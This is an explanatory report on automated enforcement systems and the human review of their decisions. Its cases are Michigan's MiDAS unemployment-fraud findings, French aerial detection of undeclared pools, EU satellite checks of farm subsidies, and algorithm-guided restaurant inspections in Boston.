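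Under Michigan law, a person commits fraud only if she was overpaid because she intentionally misrepresented or concealed something important. Records can often show an overpayment, but intent is harder to establish. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the fullest public account of MiDAS, the system had no means of establishing intent.

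MiDAS compared the benefits a person had received with the wages her employer reported for the same quarter, and flagged the case if the two overlapped. If the employer gave no weekly figures, the software spread the quarter's pay evenly over 13 weeks, much as Robodebt averaged annual income. Staff could also open a case, for example after an employer disputed a worker's stated reason for leaving.

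MiDAS then sent a questionnaire on whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers, three of which led to a finding of fraud even if the person denied any intent: that they needed the money, that someone else had reported for them, or that someone else had filed their claim. A man who truthfully answered that his daughter had filed his claim would therefore receive a finding of fraud.

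MiDAS also recorded that people had intentionally misled the agency if they did not answer the questionnaire within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Those who had chosen electronic contact got only a generic email that told them to check their accounts and did not mention fraud. The software also checked back six years, so many questionnaires went to people who no longer received benefits and had little reason to check their accounts. The US Department of Labor found that most of the intentional misrepresentation cases it examined had ended in automatic findings because people had not returned the questionnaire.

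The penalty for a first finding was twice the overpayment if it was below US$500 and four times the overpayment if it was US$500 or more, so the penalty rose from US$998 to US$2,000 when the overpayment rose from US$499 to US$500. Interest ran at 1% a month. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then intercepted her tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

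Patti Jo Cahoo, who sued over the system, received a bill for US$7,095 in benefits and a US$28,380 penalty after she failed to answer a questionnaire. She probably had a chance to answer it, since someone opened her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and she admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails. Still, ignoring an email in 2014 is weak evidence that she lied to get benefits in 2013.

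The agency's penalty and interest fund grew from US$3.1 million to US$102.5 million in four years, according to legislative figures cited in SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. The agency therefore had a financial reason not to examine its fraud findings closely, though this does not prove that it wanted the money.

### What counted as staff involvement

An employee could carry out any stage of a case except generating the questionnaire. The file showed the employee's name beside each stage a person completed and "batch" beside each stage MiDAS completed. Staff who decided cases could use the same decision trees as the software, so a name in the file doesn't establish that anyone weighed the evidence.

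An employee typed in answers that Hyon Pak had written by hand two years earlier and opened the fraud cases against him. About four hours later, "batch" closed them. Another employee swore that she had decided the cases herself, partly because Pak had not answered the agency's follow-up questions. He apparently thought they repeated ones he had already answered.

Staff were more involved in Michelle Davison's case, but it still went wrong. The agency sent her questionnaire to an address in Flint where she had probably stopped living. A later notice to the same address came back undeliverable. She then gave the agency a new address, a homeless shelter, but nobody resent the questionnaire. In January 2015 an examiner found her guilty of fraud, and his manager approved the finding. A phone call to Davison would have helped her more than the manager's review. She won a late appeal in 2017.

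A contractor, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended automation partly to "reverse the Agency culture", because staff were reluctant to find fraud when they thought the punishment too harsh. The agency's concern may have been legitimate, since reluctant officials can let real fraud pass. But the reluctance was also a safeguard, and the decision trees removed that safeguard even in cases that staff decided.

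### Why the agency turned off automatic findings

In August 2015, the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, ordered staff to switch off automatic fraud findings after employees warned her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, reproduced on FindLaw. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that his advice against the fraud decision trees "went unheeded".

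In September 2015 the Department of Labor told the agency that every finding of fraud required a complete investigation and that an automated system could not make such a finding. Moffett-Massey replied that her staff had searched the federal manuals and found no such limit. The department formally found the agency in breach of federal law two months later.

From August 2015, trained staff investigated and decided every fraud case, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The agency kept MiDAS, as Government Technology reported, but moved from full to partial automation by requiring a person to verify each finding.

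### What the agency found when it looked again

The agency published results in stages, and the best-known figure, 93%, comes from the first. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the exact count behind that figure. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports an interim result for cases with some staff involvement, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the final totals.

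| Stage of the review | Findings re-examined | Findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016: automatic findings | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Interim result, May 2017: some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Final total, August 2017: resolved by computer | 40,195 | About 34,200 | 85% |
| Final total, August 2017: referred to an investigator | 22,589 | About 9,900 | 44% |

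The final totals appear to include the earlier cases, so the rows can't be added. If all 22,427 cases from the first review are among the 40,195, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining automatic findings. The 93% rate therefore applies only to the first group and is too high for automatic findings as a whole.

A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most of the reversed cases involved people who had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. These cases were false positives for fraud, so someone overpaid by US$1,000 might still have to repay it but would no longer owe a US$4,000 penalty.

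Appeals had settled another 4,955 fraud findings, about 7% of the total. When the agency re-examined the other 93%, it reversed 70% of them. In Michigan, at least, the lack of an objection was very poor evidence that a finding was right. Drivers in Perth can object more easily because they receive a photograph and a plain accusation, while many people in Michigan learned of the finding only after the appeal deadline had passed.

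### How much did staff help?

The lower reversal rate for investigators' cases is consistent with investigators having caught many of the computer's mistakes. The agency said that the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, which gives people a chance to explain. But cases were not randomly assigned to the computer or to investigators, and the agency's review method also affects the comparison.

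According to the District Court, the reviewers reversed every finding that rested on a failure to reply. If such findings were more common among the computer's cases, that alone would raise its reversal rate. Suppose that 79% of the computer's findings and 20% of the investigators' rested on a failure to reply, and that the reviewers reversed 30% of all other findings in both groups. The overall reversal rates would then be 85% and 44%, even though investigators did no better than the computer with answered questionnaires.

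However, part of that difference could be a benefit of using staff. An investigator who phones a claimant may get an explanation from someone who would otherwise not have responded. Comparing only the answered cases would leave out this benefit.

The published totals are also compatible with investigators having done very well. If 85% of the initial flags in both groups were wrong, the computer approved all of its flags, and investigators approved every real case of fraud, then for every 100 flags investigators would have had to reject 73 of the 85 wrong ones to bring the share of wrong findings down to 44%. Telling which explanation is closer to the truth would require knowing how many flags investigators dismissed, but the agency's totals count only cases that ended in a finding of fraud.

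The division between the groups is also uncertain. In its 2017 totals, the agency classed 64% of the re-examined findings as resolved by computer. But the District Court reported an agency estimate that about 14.8% of all the findings had potentially resulted from automatic decisions. The agency may have used a narrower definition for the estimate, perhaps excluding any case in which an employee was involved. If so, many findings in the "computer" group also had some human involvement, and the 85% error rate does not measure full automation alone.

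Of the 6,872 reversals in the interim result, 72% involved wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter. The Department of Labor later disallowed this practice as proof that someone had worked in a particular week. In these cases, staff had applied a faulty rule, as they had in Robodebt's manual programme. Reversals for other reasons made up 13% of all the cases re-examined.

Some people in the 72% may have worked while claiming benefits. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which employers often did not do. A reversal could therefore mean only that the evidence was missing, but the agency should not have accused anyone of fraud without that evidence.

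In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, information had arrived after the original decision and was already in the file. About 5% involved no overpayment, so there could have been no fraud. These cases suggest that investigators needed time to make calls and permission to depart from the decision trees. They support human investigation more strongly than human approval.

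The agency was also reviewing its own work, under pressure from a lawsuit and from Congress. Its reviewers may have reversed doubtful cases to end the controversy, or upheld some to protect the agency. A fairer test would have assigned flagged cases at random to the computer or to staff, then had outside reviewers judge each decision without knowing whether the computer or staff had made it.

### Three lawsuits

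The first lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, began in federal court in April 2015. In January 2017 the judge approved an agreement to halt collections until staff reviewed each person's case, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The lawsuit ended in a settlement that February. The agency agreed to review the fraud findings from the MiDAS period, which led to refunds of about US$20.8 million.

Claimants in a second case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, sought compensation in the state courts. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people from whom the state had first taken money, such as a tax refund, on or after 9 March 2015, according to Legal News. In July 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment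 Fraud Findings* (2022).

The state settled for US$20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. More than 3,000 people were due to share the money, according to Bridge Michigan, which averages less than US$6,700 each. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reported that the judge congratulated the lawyers on recovering "100 percent" or better for the people they could represent. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reported that the agency itself put the number wrongly accused at about 40,000, so the lawyers could represent only a small minority of them.

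Cahoo, Pak, Davison and two others brought the third case in federal court against officials and contractors. In December 2020 the District Court found strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures failed to meet basic due process requirements. But it refused to let the five represent everyone affected, partly because the notices people received and the amount of human input varied from case to case.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that Moffett-Massey and Geskey were immune from the remaining claims. The four remaining claimants had been able to appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier case clearly established that this procedure was unlawful. The judges did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices violated the Constitution. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

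The appeals court gave considerable weight to the several levels of appeal open to each claimant. That makes sense when deciding whether officials broke clearly established law. But the availability of appeals is weak evidence that they protected people in practice, since they had settled only 7% of the fraud findings.

### The replacement for MiDAS

In 2022 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency chose the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS, at a projected cost of more than US$78 million over ten years. The agency expected the new system to be fully working in 2025 (*Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace aging computer system*, 2022). The replacement, MiUI, opened to employers in February 2026 and to benefit claimants on 9 November 2026.

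State officials want MiUI to automate standard procedures so that staff can spend more time on complex claims, according to Briscoe's *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (2026). The routine tasks he lists include filing a claim, confirming eligibility each week and recording job searches, but not deciding whether someone intended to commit fraud. The Department of Labor took the position in 2015 that software could not make that decision alone.

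## Inspection from the air: French property tax and European farm subsidies

In France, software searches aerial photographs for undeclared swimming pools, and an official checks each find before the tax office writes to the owner. The European Union checks farm subsidies with satellite images, but its software settles the clear cases and people review only the doubtful ones. Both systems give the pool owner or farmer a chance to correct the record before any penalty. Many people in Michigan missed that chance because they never saw the questionnaire.

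### How France finds undeclared pools

A pool normally adds 10–30% to a home's annual property tax bill, according to The Connexion's *Money, inheritance, tax, pensions*, and owners have 90 days to declare a new one. Since autumn 2021 the French tax authority, the DGFiP, has looked for undeclared pools through its Foncier innovant programme, whose operation two members of the National Assembly, Pirès Beaune and Amiel (2025), describe in *Dysfonctionnements dans la gestion des impôts locaux et leurs conséquences*.

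The national mapping institute photographs the whole country from aircraft every three years, at a resolution of 25 centimetres. Software traces the outlines of pools and buildings, compares them with owners' declarations and flags any that do not match. An official in the department examines every flag. If a pool looks real and undeclared, the tax office asks the owner to declare it. Owners without internet access can reply on a paper form, according to Echo du Mardi's *Les Impôts préviennent les propriétaires gardois de piscine non-déclarée* (2023).

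The system is partially automated, like Victoria's phone cameras, but public employees do the checking. Capgemini and Google supplied services used to build the software. The DGFiP's *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la lutte contre la fraude* states that the authority owns the models and that its contractors have no access to tax data.

The pilot covered nine departments, which have about a fifth of mainland France's taxed pools. It found 20,356 undeclared pools, equal to 5.7% of the taxed pools in those departments. The figure ranged from 2.6% in Alpes-Maritimes to 12.8% in Ardèche. The undeclared pools brought in about €9.8 million in 2022, but €5.7 million of that was back tax, which the authority can collect only once. The other €4.1 million is about €204 a year per pool.

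The DGFiP then extended the search to the rest of mainland France, and by June 2023 it had written to more than 120,000 owners. Pirès Beaune and Amiel expected about €40 million in extra revenue for 2024. They put the cost of the whole programme, which covers buildings as well as pools, at €35.2 million. The central government pays most of the costs and local authorities receive the tax.

### Why most of the flags are wrong

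More than 60% of the software's flags are false positives. The software can mistake a farm tarpaulin or solar panels for a pool or a roof. It can also assign a pool to a neighbour whose house is closer to it than the owner's. In the overseas departments, where the search began only in late 2024, developers first had to stop the software from flagging blue roofs.

The DGFiP told the two MPs that it had chosen this error rate to miss less untaxed property. Victoria's cameras involve the same trade-off, with an even larger share of flags that lead to no action.

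Critics have quoted a lower error rate than the authority has. In ActuIA's *AI and tax fraud*, Magalie Billard of the union Solidaires Finances Publiques says the software was wrong about three or four pools in ten during testing. The two figures may come from different periods or thresholds, so the software did not necessarily become less accurate.

Whether officials actually reject the false positives matters more. In the pilot, more than 94% of the owners who received letters confirmed that their pool was taxable. Suppose that 60 of every 100 flags were false and that officials approved all 40 real ones. If they had also approved all the false ones, only 40% of owners could have truthfully confirmed. To reach 94%, officials would have had to reject about 57 of the 60 false flags.

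This estimate combines two figures that may not describe the same flags, and the DGFiP does not explain how it counted owners who never replied. Still, people have little reason to confirm that they own a taxable pool when they do not. The confirmation rate is better evidence of careful validation than anything Victoria or Queensland has published about the final accuracy of their fines.

An official cannot settle every case from an aerial photograph. A pool counts as built, and therefore taxable, if it is fixed to the ground and nobody could move it without demolishing it. A removable pool may look the same from above as a permanent one. Pirès Beaune and Amiel note that officials often have to discuss the pool with its owner before deciding.

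The tax office can also easily estimate how many pools the software misses. It already had a list of more than 300,000 taxed pools in the pilot departments, so it could count how many of them the software finds in the photographs. Undeclared pools may be smaller or harder to spot, and some pools on the list may no longer exist, but the estimate would be a useful starting point. Because the photographs are public, the tax office would not face Victoria's conflict between testing the software and deleting images.

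### The surveyors' objections

If the pilot's proportions held nationally, the 120,000 letters came from about 280,000 flags. At five minutes each, checking those flags would have taken about 23,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 15 full-time staff. Searching the whole country by eye would have taken far longer. Managers in Puy-de-Dôme said their tax staff were reluctant at first but later reported that the tool saved them a good deal of time.

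The service was already shrinking when it took on this work. Full-time posts for land-registry surveyors fell from 1,156 in January 2015 to 816 in January 2025. Much of that period came before Foncier innovant, so the programme cannot explain the whole decline, but surveyors fear that it will justify further cuts. The DGFiP replies that it has recently raised recruitment and reaffirmed the surveyors' role.

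The staff's concern has some support in *L'intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques* (2024), an audit of the finance ministry's AI projects by the Cour des comptes, France's court of audit. The court found that AI could add to workloads by detecting more irregularities and by making mistakes that people then have to correct. Project teams had not documented these effects well enough, and the ministry had barely discussed them with staff representatives.

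The programme's next phase affects surveyors more directly. The DGFiP is extending the search from pools to all undeclared or wrongly taxed buildings, and will use the same photographs to update the official land map. About a third of departments had completed the detection work by May 2025, and the last group was due in 2026. Unions worry that surveyors will spend their time checking outlines on a screen and that the maps will be less precise. For example, a roof's overhang can hide the position of the walls in an aerial photograph.

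Pirès Beaune and Amiel welcome the technology but think it is too early to judge the programme, and they want the government to report the programme's results to Parliament. France Urbaine, an association of large cities, suggested comparing those results with what physical inspections would have achieved for the same money. This would be fairer than comparing the new revenue with the cost of the software, because surveyors would also have found some of the pools.

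### How satellites check a farmer's claim

Under the EU's common agricultural policy, many subsidies depend on how much land a farmer uses and what the farmer does with it. The farmer marks the fields on a digital map and applies for conditional payments. Every member state must operate an area monitoring system, which compares the claim with images from the EU's Sentinel satellites.

Ireland's agriculture department receives new satellite data every five days, according to Agriland's *Over 5,500 AMS notifications sent to farmers this year*. Its software works out whether a crop has become established, or whether a farmer has mown or grazed a field. Suppose a farmer must mow a meadow at least once to qualify for a payment. Mowing makes the meadow suddenly less green, and the grass recovers over several weeks. One image might miss the change, but a series can show roughly when it happened.

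Some fields are hard to judge from satellite images. Clouds block Sentinel-2's cameras, although Sentinel-1's radar can work through them. Even in Sentinel-2's sharpest images, each pixel is 10 metres across and covers as much ground as 1,600 pixels in the French aerial photographs. A field 20 metres wide and 100 metres long contains about 20 of these pixels, all of them along an edge, where the neighbour's crop can affect the reading.

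If the satellite data are inconclusive, an expert can examine the images, or the farmer can send a geotagged photograph, which records where and when she took it. Planet's *Geotagged Photo Application*, a guide to one company's app, explains that paying agencies also need to know whether anyone has altered the photograph, its location or its date. An inspector can visit if doubt remains. AMA, EOX and GeoVille (2024), the Austrian paying agency and two companies that work with it, describe a design that includes expert judgement and a system for geotagged photographs, and that provides evidence of non-compliance for "red" parcels.

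The European Court of Auditors examined this kind of monitoring while it was still new. Agence Europe's *Use of new imaging technologies for CAP examined by Court of Auditors* reported that the inquiry would cover the European Commission's support for the monitoring, its use in the member states and the obstacles to faster adoption. The auditors' report, *Using new imaging technologies to monitor the Common Agricultural Policy* (2020), found that progress was steady overall but slower on environmental and climate requirements. Member states have since introduced the system everywhere, according to Agence Europe's *Positive report from European Commission on delivery model for 2023-2027 CAP*.

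### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

Routing by uncertainty means software decides the cases it scores as clear and passes the rest to a person. This saves much more labour than checking every flag, and gives experts the cases where their judgement is most likely to change the result. Its weakness is that a person never sees the software's high-confidence mistakes, such as a wallet scored 99% as a phone.

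Suppose a paying agency has 100,000 fields to check. The software treats 90,000 as clear and sends the other 10,000 to experts, who decide all of them correctly. If the software is wrong about 1% of the fields it treats as clear, 900 wrong decisions remain, because the experts never see those fields.

The number of cases that reach people can also vary for reasons unrelated to how difficult the cases are. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from the British parliament into policy topics, using eight reasonable setups. Accuracy varied little, from 68.2% to 70.3%. But the share of answers for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% under a rule that would send every answer scoring below 0.99 to a person. This may be partly because, in some setups, the procedure could take the score from a point before the model's final answer.

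With that spread, the paying agency's experts might receive 900 fields or 41,000. Satellite software's scores may well be more dependable than a language model's, but an agency would have to test this before using them to plan staffing. Running several versions of the software and reviewing only the fields on which they disagree would not solve the problem either. In Yorke's experiment, all eight setups agreed with one another but not with the human coders on 191 questions, or about one in six.

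An agency can reduce the harm by letting software approve payments by itself in clear cases but requiring a person to examine the evidence before refusing one, even when the breach looks clear. If the software wrongly clears a field, the public pays a subsidy it does not owe, but if it wrongly finds a breach, a farmer may lose income she is entitled to.

### Correcting a claim before any penalty

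The Irish department sent farmers more than 5,500 notifications between June and the time of Agriland's report. The farmer in the meadow example can respond to a notification in several ways. If she has already mown, she can send a photograph. If she has not, she may still have time to mow before the season ends. She can also amend her claim if she marked the wrong field or no longer expects to meet the condition.

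The farmer is in a much better position than a driver who receives a seatbelt fine weeks after passing a camera. She can sometimes still prevent the breach, and she can correct an honest mistake before she is penalised. The authority benefits too, because her answer may reveal a software fault while the crop is still in the ground.

The advantage depends on timing. In Bulgaria, experts manually check every plot whose automatic result a farmer disputes, according to Tridge's *The expert assessments on the appeals in the CEC* (2025), which summarises a Bulgarian farming site. The December 2025 article announced the assessments for the 2024 season, too late for a farmer to mow the meadow or take a useful photograph of it.

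People also have to be able to use the correction procedure. The French tax office directed pool owners to an online property service that launched badly in 2023. Property tax offices received more than 1.6 million messages that year, up from 330,000 in 2022. Owners who wanted to explain that their pools were removable had to compete with everyone else who needed help.

Letting farmers correct claims without penalty also makes cheating less risky. Suppose a farmer falsely claims an extra €1,000 and the software detects 80% of such claims. If he can withdraw the claim freely whenever he gets a warning, he gains €200 on average. With a penalty of more than €250 each time he was caught, he would lose money on average.

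Member states must record whether each change to a claim followed a satellite warning, was made on the farmer's own initiative or had another cause. An authority could use these records to identify farmers who claim too much every year and correct only what the software notices, without punishing honest mistakes. A rule that let farmers correct the same mistake once without penalty would protect most honest farmers, though it would be harsh on someone who misunderstood a condition twice.

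France also treats pool owners leniently. The back tax cannot exceed four times the annual amount, and a late declaration can lead to a €150 fine. Someone who hid an average pool for ten years would have avoided about €2,040 in tax and might owe about €965. One reason for leniency, according to Pirès Beaune and Amiel, is that some builders tell customers that a pool will not be taxable. They propose requiring pool companies to inform buyers about the tax.

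### Testing the system in hectares

Member states must test their monitoring systems every year. The current rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 21.1.2026 amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1172* (2026), which applies from the 2026 claim year. Each state selects a representative sample of fields and compares the system's decisions with images from the same year. If the images are inconclusive, someone visits the field. If a decision relied on a farmer's photograph, the state may have a person re-examine it.

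The sample represents all the fields, so it should include some that the software cleared with confidence. The test can therefore find mistakes that reviewers would miss if they checked only the fields the software was unsure about.

States report the wrong decisions in hectares. This unit suits the purpose of the original 2022 rules, which was to give the European Commission reliable reports of how much land each measure covered. It is a weaker measure of fairness to farmers. If the software wrongly refuses one hectare to each of 50 farmers, the error is 50 hectares, the same as if it wrongly approves a single 50-hectare field and no farmer loses anything.

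The states must also count the parcels where the system found a breach, and those that still failed the conditions after the deadline for amending claims. Suppose the system finds breaches on 1,000 parcels and only 200 still fail after the deadline. Warnings may have led farmers to correct the other 800, or many of those may have been false positives. The record of what each farmer changed would help distinguish these explanations.

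If the test reveals deficiencies, the state has to propose a remedy, which may include field visits to check conditions that could not be judged conclusively by satellite. The state may then have to include the results in the following year's report.

### What field visits can find

Until 2026, the annual test also covered conditions that satellites cannot monitor. The test now excludes those conditions, and each state's ordinary controls provide the information about them. The European Commission's *Commission delivers further CAP simplification up to €215 million for farmers* (2026) presents this change as a way to reduce paperwork and farm visits. States may also count the test towards their general duty to control subsidy claims, so one visit can serve both purposes.

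An inspector on a farm may notice a problem that nobody designed the software to detect, such as a polluted stream beside a correctly declared field. She can ask the farmer why a crop failed and look at the evidence with him. Visits also provide evidence independent of the images. If agencies check satellite decisions almost entirely against other images, both the decision and the check may miss whatever is invisible from above. French surveyors also argue that a service that stops measuring buildings on the ground may eventually have few people able to tell when the map is wrong.

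The narrower test could also make the system look more accurate than subsidy control as a whole. If satellites could monitor six of a payment's ten conditions and almost never got them wrong, a good test result would still not cover the other four. The Commission replies that a test of the monitoring system should cover what that system does, and that states must still check the remaining conditions by other means. This is reasonable as long as readers do not take the result as an error rate for all subsidies.

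Supporters of satellite monitoring can also argue that a visit shows little. An inspector who arrives in September may be unable to tell whether the farmer mowed in June, while a series of images can show this. Satellites also record every field throughout the season, whereas inspectors can visit only some farms. In its 2025 proposal, reproduced by EU Monitor, the Commission added that visits burden both farmers and administrations. Its later consultation on the narrower test drew only six responses, including two from farmers' associations, and nearly all were favourable. So few responses are weak evidence of public support, although experts from the member states had also discussed the change.

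These arguments support reducing routine visits more strongly than ending visits altogether. An agency could stop sending inspectors to confirm what images already show but still visit some farms at random to test the software and look for problems it does not check for.

Geotagged photographs are an imperfect substitute. They reduce the inspector's work partly by shifting some of it to the farmer, who has to walk to the field and take a picture that the agency may not accept. In a survey described by the European Commission (2024), half of the respondents who applied for subsidies did not use mobile devices to send such photographs. About half of the others had difficulties, so only about a quarter used them without reporting a problem. According to Agriland, the Commission had required states to use the photographs in monitoring at least 70% of the relevant farm activities by 2027. In 2024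 it proposed dropping the requirement. Farmers who cannot manage the app may therefore still need an inspector to visit.

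## Restaurant inspections in Boston: officials who could overrule the ranking

In early 2016 the city of Boston tried out software that suggested which restaurants its health inspectors should visit. Inspectors still had to find any violations in person, so a bad suggestion could lead to an unnecessary visit but not a fine. They could also ignore the suggestions, and often did. They may have rejected too many, unlike staff in Michigan and under Robodebt, who approved too many of the computer's results.

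Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) concluded, in a draft marked preliminary titled *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, that the software predicted violations better than the inspectors did, but that the inspectors lost much of the benefit by overruling its ranking.

### Three rankings on one list

Boston had 20 to 30 inspectors for 22 wards and moved them to a new ward every two years. The city wanted them to visit all restaurants at least twice a year, but they did so for only 40% of them. Inspectors scored violations by seriousness: one point for something like standing water, two for a critical violation, and five for a direct risk of food poisoning, such as a fridge that is too warm.

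For the trial, each inspector first ranked the restaurants in her ward in the order she meant to visit them. A simple algorithm ranked the same restaurants by their average number of violations in past inspections. A more complex algorithm, a random forest (a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees), also used data from the review site Yelp, including ratings, prices and the text of reviews. The random forest came from a contest that attracted more than 700 sign-ups.

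The city mixed the top restaurants from all three rankings in random order on each list and asked inspectors to work down it. Inspectors knew that the city's data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but not that an algorithm had chosen them. The lists were too long to finish. Over eight weeks, inspectors visited 361 of the 1,042 restaurants listed, so they had not necessarily rejected the ones they didn't visit.

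Glaeser and colleagues mainly compared restaurants that at least one method had placed in its top 20.

| Who placed the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Inspected | Share inspected | Average points per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 171 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple average only | 97 | 28 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Complex model only | 108 | 29 | 27% | 11.8 |
| Two or three methods | 176 | 52 | 30% | 14.5 |
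| All | 674 | 280 | 42% | 9.2 |

The restaurants chosen by the algorithms scored about five violation points more than those the inspectors chose, roughly one extra violation of the most serious kind. The complex model beat the simple average by only 0.15 points, though the trial was too small to rule out a difference between the two of about four points in either direction. A city could apparently have had most of the gain using a spreadsheet of old inspections, without any Yelp data.

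Inspectors were about twice as likely to visit restaurants that only they had ranked as restaurants that a single algorithm had ranked. If they had visited all four groups at the same rate, and the unvisited restaurants resembled the visited ones in their group, the average inspection would have found 10.3 points instead of 9.2, a gain of 12%. The gain is fairly modest because the inspectors' own choices made up so much of the list.

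### Did inspectors have good reasons to depart from the list?

An inspector may know things that past records do not contain. One manager in another city told the researchers that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more visits around the start of the season, when they are busier. Inspectors may also accept finding fewer violations to meet another of the department's goals, such as less driving.

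Glaeser and colleagues looked for signs of the second kind of reason and found few. The inspectors said afterwards that the list ignored distance, but they had often driven past a closer restaurant that an algorithm had recommended. Restaurants ranked only by the inspectors had gone 181 days since their last inspection, compared with 165 and 153 days for the two algorithms' choices, but the differences could be due to chance. The inspectors also did not find more of the most serious violations or focus on restaurants with more Yelp reviews.

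The distance test is weaker than it looks because it measures only one trip at a time. The nearest recommended restaurant may be in the wrong direction for the rest of the day's visits.

The researchers suspect that inspectors relied on rules of thumb. People involved in the trial said inspectors associated violations with older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants. Restaurants ranked only by the inspectors had been open for an average of 7.3 years, compared with 1.7 years for those chosen by the complex model and 3.2 years for those chosen by the simple one. Distrust of algorithms, which laboratory studies have found in people who see them make mistakes, is a less likely explanation because nobody had told the inspectors that an algorithm was involved.

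Their knowledge of individual restaurants is harder to test. Among restaurants that both algorithms had ranked highly, those the inspector had also ranked averaged 15.8 points, and those she had left out averaged 14.9. Her agreement therefore added little information, although the sample is small.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how clean the unvisited restaurants were. Inspectors went to only 57 of the 205 restaurants that a single algorithm had recommended. If they recognised the dirtiest ones and skipped the rest, the algorithms would look better than they were. The algorithms' lists would be no better than the inspectors' own only if the 148 unvisited restaurants averaged less than about 4.9 points.

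Glaeser and colleagues checked whether inspectors had chosen restaurants ranked higher on the algorithms' lists, and found that they had not. This check would not detect an inspector who used experience to pick out dirty restaurants regardless of rank. But inspectors who could do that should also have put dirtier restaurants on their own lists, and the restaurants on those lists averaged only 6.8 points.

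In the published version of the study, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) are slightly less critical of the inspectors. They say inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to serve the organisation's other goals, but without substantially advancing those goals overall.

### Goals that the points leave out

The number of violations found is a reasonable measure of whether inspectors went to dirty kitchens, but it is less useful for deciding whether the city should follow the algorithm for years.

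Fairness is one consideration the algorithms left out. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that the algorithms were more likely than inspectors to choose restaurants serving ethnic cuisine. Some inspection departments are sensitive to such targeting, and the researchers say managers would have to build limits on it into the software. The trial could not show whether the algorithms would treat districts fairly, because it ranked restaurants separately within each ward. A single ranking for the whole city might send most inspectors to a few neighbourhoods.

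Targeting inspections could also weaken deterrence. A restaurant owner may keep the kitchen clean because an inspector could arrive any day. If the city visits only places with bad records, an owner with a good record has less reason to do so. An eight-week trial would end before many owners noticed the change.

All 29 departments that the researchers interviewed for the draft left the final choice of visits to inspectors, and two said that having this choice helped protect inspectors from burnout. In one department that offered algorithmic recommendations, 39% of the 36 inspectors never used them, and only four used them every week. Boston continued to explore targeting for a few years and then returned to its old system.

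### Tax inspectors who chose better than the algorithm

A larger experiment in Senegal had the opposite result. Tax inspectors chose half of the country's annual audits, and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. They were also 17 percentage points less likely to take place, which resembles what happened in Boston, but the inspectors in Senegal had better grounds for preferring their own choices.

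The size of the gap is uncertain. Another version of the abstract of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* gives it as 89%. An early draft, *How To Target Enforcement* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2021), found equal rates of evasion in the two groups, and the inspectors were ahead on fines because they had picked larger firms. The inspectors did better in all three versions, but by very different amounts.

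Boston's algorithms had about nine years of inspection results to learn from. Senegal had no comparable record of which firms had evaded tax, so the designers of its algorithm wrote a formula closer to international best practice. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) cites this difference and the tax inspectors' high skill to explain why its experiment in Dakar favoured software.

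That experiment tested how to value properties, not how to choose whom to inspect. Officials in 47 neighbourhoods used their judgement, while in 47 others an algorithm combined satellite images with details that officials had recorded on site. The algorithm's values were 45% closer than the officials' to those of professional assessors. A version that used no information from officials was 56% closer, because officials had entered some details wrongly. However, officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest properties, and Knebelmann and colleagues suggest letting them value the bottom fifth if the government most wants to avoid overvaluation there.

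Together, these experiments suggest that letting officials overrule software is most useful when the officials know a lot and the software has poor data. A department can find out whether this applies to it only by checking results, and the usual records of past inspections are a poor basis for that check.

### How past inspections mislead the software

Suppose 20% of restaurants in each of a city's two districts have a serious violation. Last year inspectors found 180 violations in 900 visits to the north and 20 in 100 visits to the south. Software trained on the violation totals will rank the north as nine times worse, because inspectors went there nine times as often. If inspectors follow the ranking, next year's records will again show most violations in the north, and the ranking will seem correct.

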